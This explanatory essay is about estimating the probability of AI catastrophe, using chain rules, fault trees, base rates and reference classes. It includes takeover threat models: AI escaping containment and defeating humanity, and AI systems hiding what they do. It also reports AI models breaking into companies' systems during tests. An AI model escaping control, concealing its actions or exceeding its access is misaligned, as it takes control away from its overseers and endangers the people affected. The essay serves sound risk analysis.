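# Unlikely chains of events and AI catastrophe: estimating the probability and weighing it against likelier harms

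## The question and the terms needed to answer it

"AI catastrophe" usually means a very large disaster, up to and including human extinction, that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible. None has happened, so people who write about it work from scenarios, most of which have several steps. In a simple four-step scenario, developers build a highly capable AI system, the system pursues an aim that harms people, the safeguards that should have stopped it fail, and society does not recover. The disaster happens only if all four steps happen, so anyone deciding how much to worry about it or spend on preventing it needs some idea of how probable the whole sequence is.

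That question moved from specialist circles into the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and accused it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He was speaking for himself, not the company, and later called the risk from today's models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

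### The terms

A *base rate* is how often an event of a given kind has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the *reference class*. If 40 of every 1,000 drivers in a city had an accident last year, the base rate for drivers in that city is 4%. Choosing the reference class takes judgement. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use car insurance as an example. An insurer can narrow the class to drivers of a certain age or owners of a certain type of car, and the estimate changes by perhaps 20%, which an insurance company can tolerate. They think human extinction through AI has no usable reference class.

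A *chain* is a scenario that happens only if several events all happen. For example, a tenant is locked out overnight only if she forgets her key, her flatmate is away and the neighbour with a spare key is away too.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that certain others have happened. The tenant's neighbour may be away one night in twenty over the whole year, but one night in two when the flatmate is away, because both of them travel at Christmas. Her calculation should use one in two, since one in twenty would make a night on the doorstep look ten times rarer than it is. Christmas is a *common cause*, a single fact that makes several steps of the chain more likely at the same time.

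*Alternative routes* are different chains of events that can each lead to the same outcome on their own. The tenant also spends the night outside if she has her key but the lock jams and no locksmith will come. For AI, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad routes that worry experts: people could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or lose control of it. The four-step chain above belongs to the loss-of-control route, so an estimate of its probability, even a very low one, doesn't include the danger from AI used as a weapon.

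*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 5% chance of breaking a $600 phone is an expected loss of $30, so insurance against breaking it is worth about $30 to an owner who can afford a new phone. Using the same arithmetic for very small chances of enormous disasters is much more controversial.

Ordinary forecasts can depend on chains of events too. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecasting system gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and listed requirements that would all have to be met. New treatments would have to work against more than 200 cold-causing viruses and get through trials and approval in time. People who do not much mind a cold would have to be willing to use them. Someone would also have to measure the fall, and the United States does not routinely count colds.

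Two features of that list matter for AI catastrophe as well. It includes measurement, which is needed only to prove that infections have halved, so an estimate of the probability that they halve should leave that step out. The explanation also assumed that AI would not greatly speed up medical research. If it did, several of the other steps would become more likely at once.

### Two opposite errors

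People can overestimate or underestimate the probability of a chain of events. A detailed story can make the chain seem too likely, an effect psychologists have studied for decades. Each added detail makes the disaster easier to picture but is also one more thing that has to happen, so the full story can never be more probable than a version that leaves some details out.

Multiplication can produce the reverse mistake, which critics call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. An analyst splits a disaster into many steps, cautiously gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number that depends more on the count of steps than on any knowledge of the danger. Even with the four-step chain, the result is sensitive to the estimate for each step. Someone who gives each step a 30% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, gets 0.8% for the whole chain, while someone who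 gives each step 60% gets 13%. A twofold difference at every step becomes a sixteenfold difference in the result. Neither 30% nor 60% is an absurd answer to a question such as whether the safeguards would fail, which is probably one reason thoughtful people reach such different estimates.

### How probable, how bad, and how much an action helps

Arguments about AI risk often mix three separate questions: how probable the disaster is, how bad it would be, and how much a given action would change either. Safety engineers have long treated probability and severity separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. It also cites an international product safety standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and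 its severity.

Neither definition includes the effect of an action, although decisions usually depend on it. Suppose that one disaster has a probability of 10%, and the best available measure would lower it to 9.9%. Another disaster, equally bad, has a probability of 1%, and a measure of the same cost would lower it to 0.5%. The second measure does five times as much good, but someone who compared only the probabilities of the disasters would fund the first.

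One way to estimate the effect of action is to ask experts directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, both if organisations and governments carry on as they do now and if they adopt pragmatic safety measures. If nothing changed, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, defined much more broadly than mass death. With the measures in place, five stayed above 10%. These figures are the experts' estimates of what safety measures would achieve, and nobody has yet measured the actual effect.

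Much of the September argument mixed the questions up. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the end-of-the-world fears absurd and said the constant focus on them had made matters worse in a world where AI is already doing harm. Those claims are separate, because talk of extinction could be harmful or harmless whether the probability of extinction is zero or 10%. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz also warned that panic over the forecasts raises the risk, because frightened people may hand power to whoever promises them safety. Her argument is about how to respond to the forecasts and gives no reason to revise the probability they assign to extinction.

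Artem Dinaburg, the chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, was more careful. AI models had broken into real companies' computer systems during tests that summer. Coxon and Hubinger saw the break-ins as possible early signs of catastrophe, while Dinaburg regarded them as security incidents. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Dinaburg would not predict the future. He argued only that if the immediate problem is AI agents touching systems they should not touch, better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. People with almost any view of the odds of extinction can accept that advice.

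### Extinction, mass death, loss of control and smaller disasters

People use the word "catastrophe" for at least four different outcomes, and constantly compare estimates of one with estimates of another.

Extinction means the death of all humans, or of so many that forecasters count it as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which Hadshar describes, set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

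In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. At that threshold, more than 800 million people would die, far more than in any war or epidemic of the last hundred years, and more than seven billion would survive. Forecasters often use *catastrophe* in this sense, and the word has that meaning below unless a source defines it differently.

Permanent loss of human control is a different kind of outcome because it need not kill many people. AI systems could hold all effective power while most humans lived on, even in a growing economy, with no way to take that power back. Many writers count this as an *existential* catastrophe, a term that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reserves for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An estimate can change a great deal depending on whether it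 covers loss of control or extinction. Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) used a range of historical comparisons, which gave an average chance of roughly 16% to 26% that advanced AI takes control of the resources humans now hold, compared with 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070.

Smaller disasters have much lower thresholds, and no two sources seem to agree on them. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also starts at 50 deaths, but its financial threshold is $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if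 it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would meet their definition even if it killed no one. Their "more than 10%" and Hubinger's "more than 10%" therefore refer to very different outcomes.

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold for calling something a catastrophe. In a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause one of the smaller disasters by 2050, but a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI advances, that it would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by then.

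News coverage in September was imprecise about both the outcome and the date. Hubinger wrote about the death of all humans. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented Christiano's statement as support for the extinction warning. The Irish Times reported a forecast that humanity had a more than 10% chance of dying out by 2030, but Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The earlier date seems to come from Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no percentage.

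The informal term *p(doom)* refers to a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable. It makes such slips easy because, as Scribner notes, some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

### The range of informed opinion

Even when the outcome is fixed, informed people disagree enormously about its probability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Hubinger's figure is at least 25 times as high and covers a much shorter period. The tournament ended before the release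 of ChatGPT, so its participants had not seen the progress that alarms him. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has recently given 10% to 20%, that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%.

Calling AI catastrophe "frightening but unlikely" therefore takes a side in this dispute. A writer who starts from that view and asks only why people fear something so improbable has assumed that LeCun is right and Hinton is wrong. Starting from a 10% probability and asking only what to do about it also assumes an answer, this time in Hinton's favor.

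Some critics reject such estimates altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because governments owe the public a justification for costly rules and nobody can justify these numbers. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but takes the spread of predictions as a sign that the forecasters are clueless. Even Hinton calls such figures wild guesses. The economist Tim Harford suspects that swapping p(doom) figures may be a way to avoid serious conversations about regulating AI and defending against its harms.

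These objections are good reasons to distrust a single number quoted without its reasoning, but they give less support to the idea that a government can avoid judging probability. A ministry that refuses to use any estimate still has to permit or restrict the release of a powerful model, and each choice makes sense only if the risk falls within some range.

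## Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of events

Estimating the probability of a scenario with several steps involves multiplying probabilities. The multiplication rule is simple and always correct, but people get bad answers when they use the wrong numbers or mistake the result for the probability of something else.

### The chain rule

For three events A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

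The example of the locked-out tenant shows why the multiplication rule holds. Suppose that in 10,000 nights she forgets her key on 200. On 20 of those 200 nights her flatmate is away, and on 10 of those 20 the neighbour with the spare key is away too. She is locked out on 10 nights in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer, because the 200s and the 20s cancel in 200/10,000 × 20/200 × 10/20, leaving 10/10,000.

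That calculation is valid even if the events are not independent, meaning that one of them changes the probability of the others. Independence is needed only for the shortcut of replacing P(C given A and B) with P(C). In the tenant's case, the shortcut makes the answer ten times too low.

A longer chain requires multiplying more probabilities, each conditional on the events already included. An analyst can include the events in any order, starting with whichever is easiest to judge, even if it happens last.

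### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the individual probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can give an answer that is wrong by much more than a factor of ten. If four steps each have a probability of 0.3 and are independent, the chain has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or less than 1%.

Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the world is dangerous and each step has a probability of 0.9, and a 75% chance that it is safer and each step has a probability of 0.1. Each step still has an average probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so an analyst who checked the steps separately would notice no difference. But the probability of all four steps is now 0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 0.164, about twenty times as high as 0.3⁴ = 0.0081.

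The chain rule also gives 0.164 if the analyst conditions each step on the earlier ones having happened. The first step has a probability of 0.3. If it happens, the probability that the world is the dangerous one rises from 25% to 75%, which raises the probability of the second step to 0.7. The third step then has a probability of about 0.87 and the fourth about 0.90, because each step that happens is further evidence that the world is the dangerous one.

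The steps toward an AI catastrophe could have common causes. For example, if making AI systems do what people intend turns out far harder than developers expect, the systems are more likely to have harmful aims and the safeguards are more likely to fail.

Ignoring dependence did harm in the English murder trial of Sally Clark, whose conviction for killing her two babies the Court of Appeal later quashed. A medical witness squared an estimated rate of cot death in families like hers to get a probability of 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), Peter Green called the calculation invalid because it assumes that cot deaths in a family are independent, when unknown genetic or environmental factors may make a second death much more likely after a first. He added that the error was probably very large and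 almost certainly counted against the defendant.

The mathematics magazine Plus recalculated the probability using a rate of 1 in 1,303 for a first cot death and a rough figure of 1 in 100 for a second in the same family. The result is about 1 in 130,000, some 560 times the figure the jury heard. The higher starting rate accounts for a factor of about 7, and the conditional probability for a factor of about 85. With 650,000 births a year in England and Wales, the new estimate implies around five such families a year. A cot-death charity knew of one or two, so the estimate may be somewhat high, but the figure from the trial implied one case in a century.

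The same mistake can make a set of safeguards look far better than it is. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each have a 0.1 probability of failing, with disaster occurring only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, it is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

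Dung and Mai then checked seven real methods of aligning AI systems against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three methods easiest to apply to today's models share almost all their weaknesses, largely because all three depend on the same way of training models. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It gives a reason to reject figures like one in ten billion, but it doesn't measure how correlated the methods' failures are.

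Analysts can track dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The four-step example needs one node for the kind of world, with an arrow from it to each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks because they suit cases like a cyberattack whose later stages depend on the earlier ones, and because analysts can revise the estimates as test results and incidents come in. However, the networks require many judgements. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and experts struggle to supply even a few that are well calibrated.

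### Other routes to the same outcome

A chain is one way of reaching an outcome, so its probability is only a minimum for the outcome as a whole. To find the total, engineers draw a *fault tree*, which starts from the unwanted outcome at the top and works down to its causes. An AND gate joins events that must all happen. An OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. The tenant's tree looks like this:

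```
Tenant spends the night outside: 15 nights in 10,000
 OR
 ├── Locked out without a key: 10 nights
 │    AND
 │    ├── she forgets her key (200 nights)
 │    ├── her flatmate is away (1 in 10 of those)
 │    └── the neighbour is away (1 in 2 of those)
 └── Locked out with a key: 5 nights
      AND
      ├── the lock jams (20 nights)
      └── no locksmith will come (1 in 4 of those)
```

She has her key in one route and not in the other, so the two cannot happen on the same night and their probabilities can be added. If two routes can happen together, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so we subtract it once: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). With many independent routes, it is easier to calculate the probability that none of them happens and subtract it from 1. If four independent routes each have a probability of 0.3, the probability that none happens is 0.7⁴ ≈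 0.24, so the outcome has a probability of about 0.76.

A common cause makes it less likely that at least one of the four routes happens. If each route's probability of 0.3 comes from the mixture of a dangerous and a safer world, the probability of at least one falls from 0.76 to 0.51, because the disasters tend to occur together in the dangerous world, and only one is needed. An analyst who overlooks a common cause will therefore underestimate the probability of a chain and overestimate that of a set of alternative routes.

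An *event tree* instead works forward from something that has gone wrong, such as the forgotten key. It branches at each point where a safeguard either works or fails, so it also shows the endings in which the tenant gets in. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of both diagrams to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants. They warn that the method depends on engineers being able to list the ways a system may fail, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use for almost anything.

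Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one AI scenario, in which a system improves itself until it can dominate humanity and then causes a global catastrophe. Near the top of the tree, six conditions meet in AND gates:

- Self-improvement of this kind is possible.
- People build a system that can do it.
- Attempts to contain the system fail.
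- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought many of them were too uncertain. The tree is still useful for spotting causes shared by several failures. For instance, a developer in a hurry might do badly at both containment and goal design. But the tree covers only one loss-of-control scenario.

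The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two ways of modelling AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith's model has six premises that must all be true for disaster to occur, while Nate Soares lists conditions any one of which could cause it. The choice of model affects the estimate even before anyone assigns probabilities. A disaster that needs several conditions can be no more probable than the least probable of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions would cause is at least as probable as the most probable of them. The entry treats both models as simplifications, since real disasters mix the two.

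A long list of routes can mislead as badly as a long list of steps. Suppose an analyst thinks of twenty independent ways for AI to cause a disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. The probability that at least one happens is about 18%. If the analyst gives each one 5%, because 1% seems too low for a plausible story, the result is about 64%. The routes may also be less independent than they look, if most of them depend on one assumption about how hard AI is to control.

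### Uncertain probabilities

An analyst can usually give only a range for the probability of a step. Suppose a chain has three steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.9 or 0.1, independently of the others. That makes eight equally likely combinations of probabilities.

| Steps with a true probability of 0.9 | Combinations | Probability of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.729 |
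| 2 | 3 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

The mean of the eight results is 0.125, but half of them are 0.009 or lower. Only one is above the mean, and it accounts for almost three quarters of the mean. One analyst could therefore truthfully report a risk of 12.5%, while another reported a 50% chance that the risk was below 1%.

Someone with a single decision to make needs the mean. Suppose a company would lose $1 billion if the chain happened and could prevent it for $50 million. The company does not know which of the eight combinations is true, so its chance of losing the billion is 12.5% and its expected loss is $125 million, which makes prevention worth buying. A manager who used the 0.9% figure would calculate an expected loss of $9 million and decide against it.

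The spread of results is useful for deciding whether to find out more before choosing whether to buy the measure. If a study could reveal the three true probabilities, the company would buy the measure only in the half of cases where the chain has a probability of 0.081 or more. That would save it about $21 million on average, so the study would be worth up to that much.

Software for risk analysis does the same thing on a larger scale. In FAIR, a method for estimating cyber risk that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts give a range for each factor, and a program repeatedly draws values from those ranges to build a distribution of results. Quoting only the median of that distribution can make a chain of very uncertain steps look many times safer than it is. If the uncertainty has a common cause, the mean is even higher. In the example, the mean rises from 0.125 to 0.365 when the three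 steps are either all at 0.9 or all at 0.1.

### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of nomination at 2%.

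By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but bettors on prediction markets put it at about 74%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, considered this a clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy, which he had earlier called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because people commit it while trying to avoid finding detailed stories too probable. He mainly objected that Silver had probably not conditioned on the earlier stages. In August, Silver thought Trump was a weak candidate and pictured him as one when imagining him trying to collect delegates in the spring. But a Trump who had already won in the winter would be a much stronger candidate.

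Yudkowsky thinks this is hard to get right even for people who know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. He also complains that analysts often forget alternative routes, though he does not think this mattered much in Silver's case.

Finally, he argues that people prefer middling probabilities and that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages. The market price in March implied about a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Either figure would have sounded overconfident the summer before. The problem grows with the number of steps. If an event has a true probability of 90% and an analyst splits it into twenty equal steps, each step needs a probability of 99.5%. An analyst who never goes above 95% for a step gets at most 36% for the whole chain.

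Silver's own explanation was different. According to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), the biggest problem was that the early figures did not come from a statistical model. They were subjective odds written as percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. There was also little data for building a model, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Silver also thought he should have started from a probability of 10% to 12%, according to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016).

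The two explanations are compatible, and the error at each stage may have been small. Silver would have reached 10% to 12% by giving each of the six stages about 70% instead of 50%. Trump's victory does not show that even 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. The market price in March is better evidence of a mistake. As *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, and the likelier mistake was to think that Trump would still have only even odds at each of the last two stages after passing the first four.

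### The case for breaking an event into steps

The chain rule is a theorem, and every error on the list is an error in the inputs, so Yudkowsky went too far when he concluded that nobody should ever reason this way. The programmer Jeff Kaufman made this argument after Yudkowsky called his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

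In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) he answered that his probabilities were conditional. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also looked for alternative routes to revival and found none that mattered. He admitted that his first version had contained too many categories of "other" problems, which together came to a 75% chance of failure, and said he had corrected this. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will get through each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

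Forecasting provides little evidence about the method. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team, who remembered its best forecasters using the method all the time. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,463 explanations that the project's forecasters wrote between 2011 and 2015. Fewer than 1% contained an explicit breakdown into smaller problems, too few to test whether such breakdowns are associated with accuracy. Half the explanations were no longer than 35 words, so some forecasters may have done the calculations without writing them down.

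But a forecast that isn't broken into steps hides how much has to go wrong. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made this argument in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with modern methods would kill everyone. Someone who gives each of five steps a 90% chance should give the whole chain a 59% chance. To be 95% sure of the disaster, they would have to be about 99% sure of every step.

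Bentham's Bulldog's own figures were much lower:

- a 90% chance that people build AI capable of taking over
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe
- a 30% chance that better methods fail as well
- a 40% chance that nobody catches the danger in time and shuts the systems down
- an 80% chance that the AI can then defeat humanity

The product is 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that each figure assumed the failure of the earlier safeguards.

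Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the fallacy is notorious, replied that saying so is not enough. Bentham's Bulldog had also argued from a general uncertainty about each step, and Harms showed where that can lead by applying the same method to survival. To survive superintelligent AI for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it every year. Someone with no particular knowledge about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. Multiplying that figure over a hundred years gives a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms did not offer this as a serious estimate. The calculation has the same structure as the list of twenty routes to disaster, because humanity has to avoid every route to avoid disaster.

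The 2.6% estimate looks sensitive to conditioning. If ordinary training and then better methods had both failed, alignment would probably be a harder problem than the blogger now believes, and the AI systems might be better at hiding what they were doing. Raising the third figure from 30% to 60% and the fourth from 40% to 60% would triple the total to 7.8%. That doesn't make 7.8% the right answer, but listing the steps lets a critic see which numbers to dispute, which a bare "about 3%" would not.

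*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) makes a similar compromise for AI forecasters. It tells them to combine chained conditional probabilities step by step, never by mental arithmetic. Because "a guess run through a formula is still a guess", it also tells them to treat the result as one more piece of evidence.

### A procedure

An analyst can look for signs of most of the errors above. The estimate by Bentham's Bulldog is convenient to practise on.

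1. Fix the outcome and the date. The 2.6% covers both extinction and a radical loss of human power, at any time up to the very distant future, so it is not comparable with a forecast of extinction by 2100.

2. Condition each step on all the earlier ones, and describe the world they imply before choosing a number. By the fourth step, two kinds of alignment method have failed on AI that is capable of taking over.

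3. Test for common causes. Pick a fact that would make several steps likelier, such as alignment being very hard, estimate the whole chain once with it and once without it, and average the two results according to how probable the fact is.

4. Add the other routes and subtract any overlap. Bentham's Bulldog separately gave an 8% chance to disaster through human misuse of AI. With that included, the total is about 10%, four times the figure for the chain.

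5. Repeat the estimate with fewer steps. The second and third steps together imply a 9% chance that every alignment method fails. If the same person, asked directly, would say 20%, the total for the chain more than doubles, and one of the two answers has to change.

6. Write out the steps for the opposite conclusion. The probability that the disaster happens and the probability that it does not must add up to 100%, and when separate estimates of the two do not, at least one is wrong. Green made a related point about the Clark trial. The rarity of two cot deaths in one family meant little to the jury until somebody asked how rare it is for a parent to murder two babies.

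## Base rates for disasters that have never happened

Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash from past crashes, but there have been no AI catastrophes to estimate from. A limited record without disasters is compatible with many levels of risk, and simple statistics can show the range. This weakens the argument in *Red teaming existential risk from AI* that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero.

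### What a record of zero can show

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p of happening in any year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that n years pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a value of p makes that chance less than 5%, then n years without a disaster are good evidence against that value. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when n is larger than about 30, so statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Likewise, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 1 in 1,000.

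AI research is about 70 years old, so the same rule puts an upper bound of 3/70, or about 4%, on the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. The actual risk could be much lower. If it were 1% a year, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 70 years, and if it were one in a billion, seeing none would be almost certain.

Laplace's *rule of succession* puts the probability of an event in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n trials. After 70 years with no catastrophe, the estimate for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. Laplace assumed that, before any evidence, the probability of an event was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without. When the real record contains no catastrophes, the estimate is above zero only because of the imaginary one. Another common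 starting assumption adds half a year of each kind, which lowers the estimate to 0.7%.

Over longer periods the rule gives stranger results. It implies a 50% chance of at least one AI catastrophe in the next 70 years, and the same chance for anything else that has not happened in the last 70, such as the Moon leaving its orbit.

Both rules also assume that conditions stay the same, but AI has changed. For most of those 70 years, AI programs did things such as playing draughts and could not have killed 800 million people, however badly they malfunctioned. If only the four years since the release of ChatGPT count as real trials, the upper bound rises to 53% a year, which excludes very little. Even those four years are weak evidence about systems far more capable than today's. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so any record people have will show no extinction.

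### Choosing the reference class

An analyst can get a longer historical record by treating advanced AI as one case of a broader category, or reference class. Freitas-Groff tried several such classes and calculated the fifty-year chance of human extinction that each implied. Three of them correspond to common arguments about AI.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
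| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Species exposed to a newly arrived, more capable species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

Using the class of alleged threats is a more careful way of arguing that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. The class excludes prophecies and includes only dangers whose probability someone has tried to calculate. The main objection is that a capable AI system might respond to attempts to stop it, unlike an asteroid. On the other side, Freitas-Groff mentions that the danger from AI may be more speculative than these threats and so deserve a lower probability.

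New technologies are perhaps the most natural comparison for AI. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt observes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe as he defines it. The presence of a new technology therefore cannot by itself raise the risk far above the historical rate, and anyone who thinks AI is much more dangerous has to explain what is different about it.

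Since no invention has caused extinction, the percentages in this row depend heavily on the starting assumption, which adds half an event to the count. They also depend on how many inventions are on the list. The 0.6% comes from counting about 80 threatening inventions, and the 6.3% from counting about seven. Whether an invention once seemed threatening is a matter of opinion, so two careful people's estimates could differ tenfold before they consider anything specific to AI.

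Many arguments for worrying about AI compare its arrival to that of a new species. Large animals died out in many places soon after humans arrived, and mammals that people brought to islands wiped out native birds. Someone who counts only earlier human species can get an extinction rate close to 100%, because *Homo sapiens* is the only one left. But hunting and habitat loss may have no counterpart in AI. People also design AI systems, test them and can refuse to release them, whereas the extinct animals had no influence over how humans developed.

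The averages in the table differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Critics call disputes like this "reference-class tennis" because each side can always choose a class that suits it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons bears on the central uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff nevertheless thinks that a set of reference classes is a useful place to start, and that most of them do not support a better-than-even chance of doom.

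Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a thousandfold range is too wide to base a policy on, but the exercise shows what someone has to believe to hold a given view. A person who puts the risk at 0.005% is treating AI as similar to an asteroid, and others could reasonably ask why.

### The reactor study and the accidents that followed

Nuclear engineers once had to estimate the risk of a disaster that had not yet happened, and there has since been time to check their estimates. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of a very severe accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

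In 1966, General Electric estimated the chance of a reactor accident at one in a million per year, according to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014). The company assumed that each of a reactor's three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years and that an accident required all three to fail together, so it multiplied the three probabilities. The result is correct only if no single event can disable more than one subsystem.

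The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more thorough. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years drawing event trees and fault trees for thousands of possible accidents. They used failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

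American commercial reactors of the kind they studied had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could support an upper bound no lower than 1.5% per reactor per year, which is 300 times the team's estimate. The evidence for a risk below that bound had to come from the team's model.

According to the NRC's own history, the study's summary presented the low figures so confidently that it hid their uncertainty. After an outside review, the commission announced that it did not consider the study's numerical estimates of overall risk reliable. Shortly afterwards, in March 1979, a cooling malfunction and human error melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An explosion and fire destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

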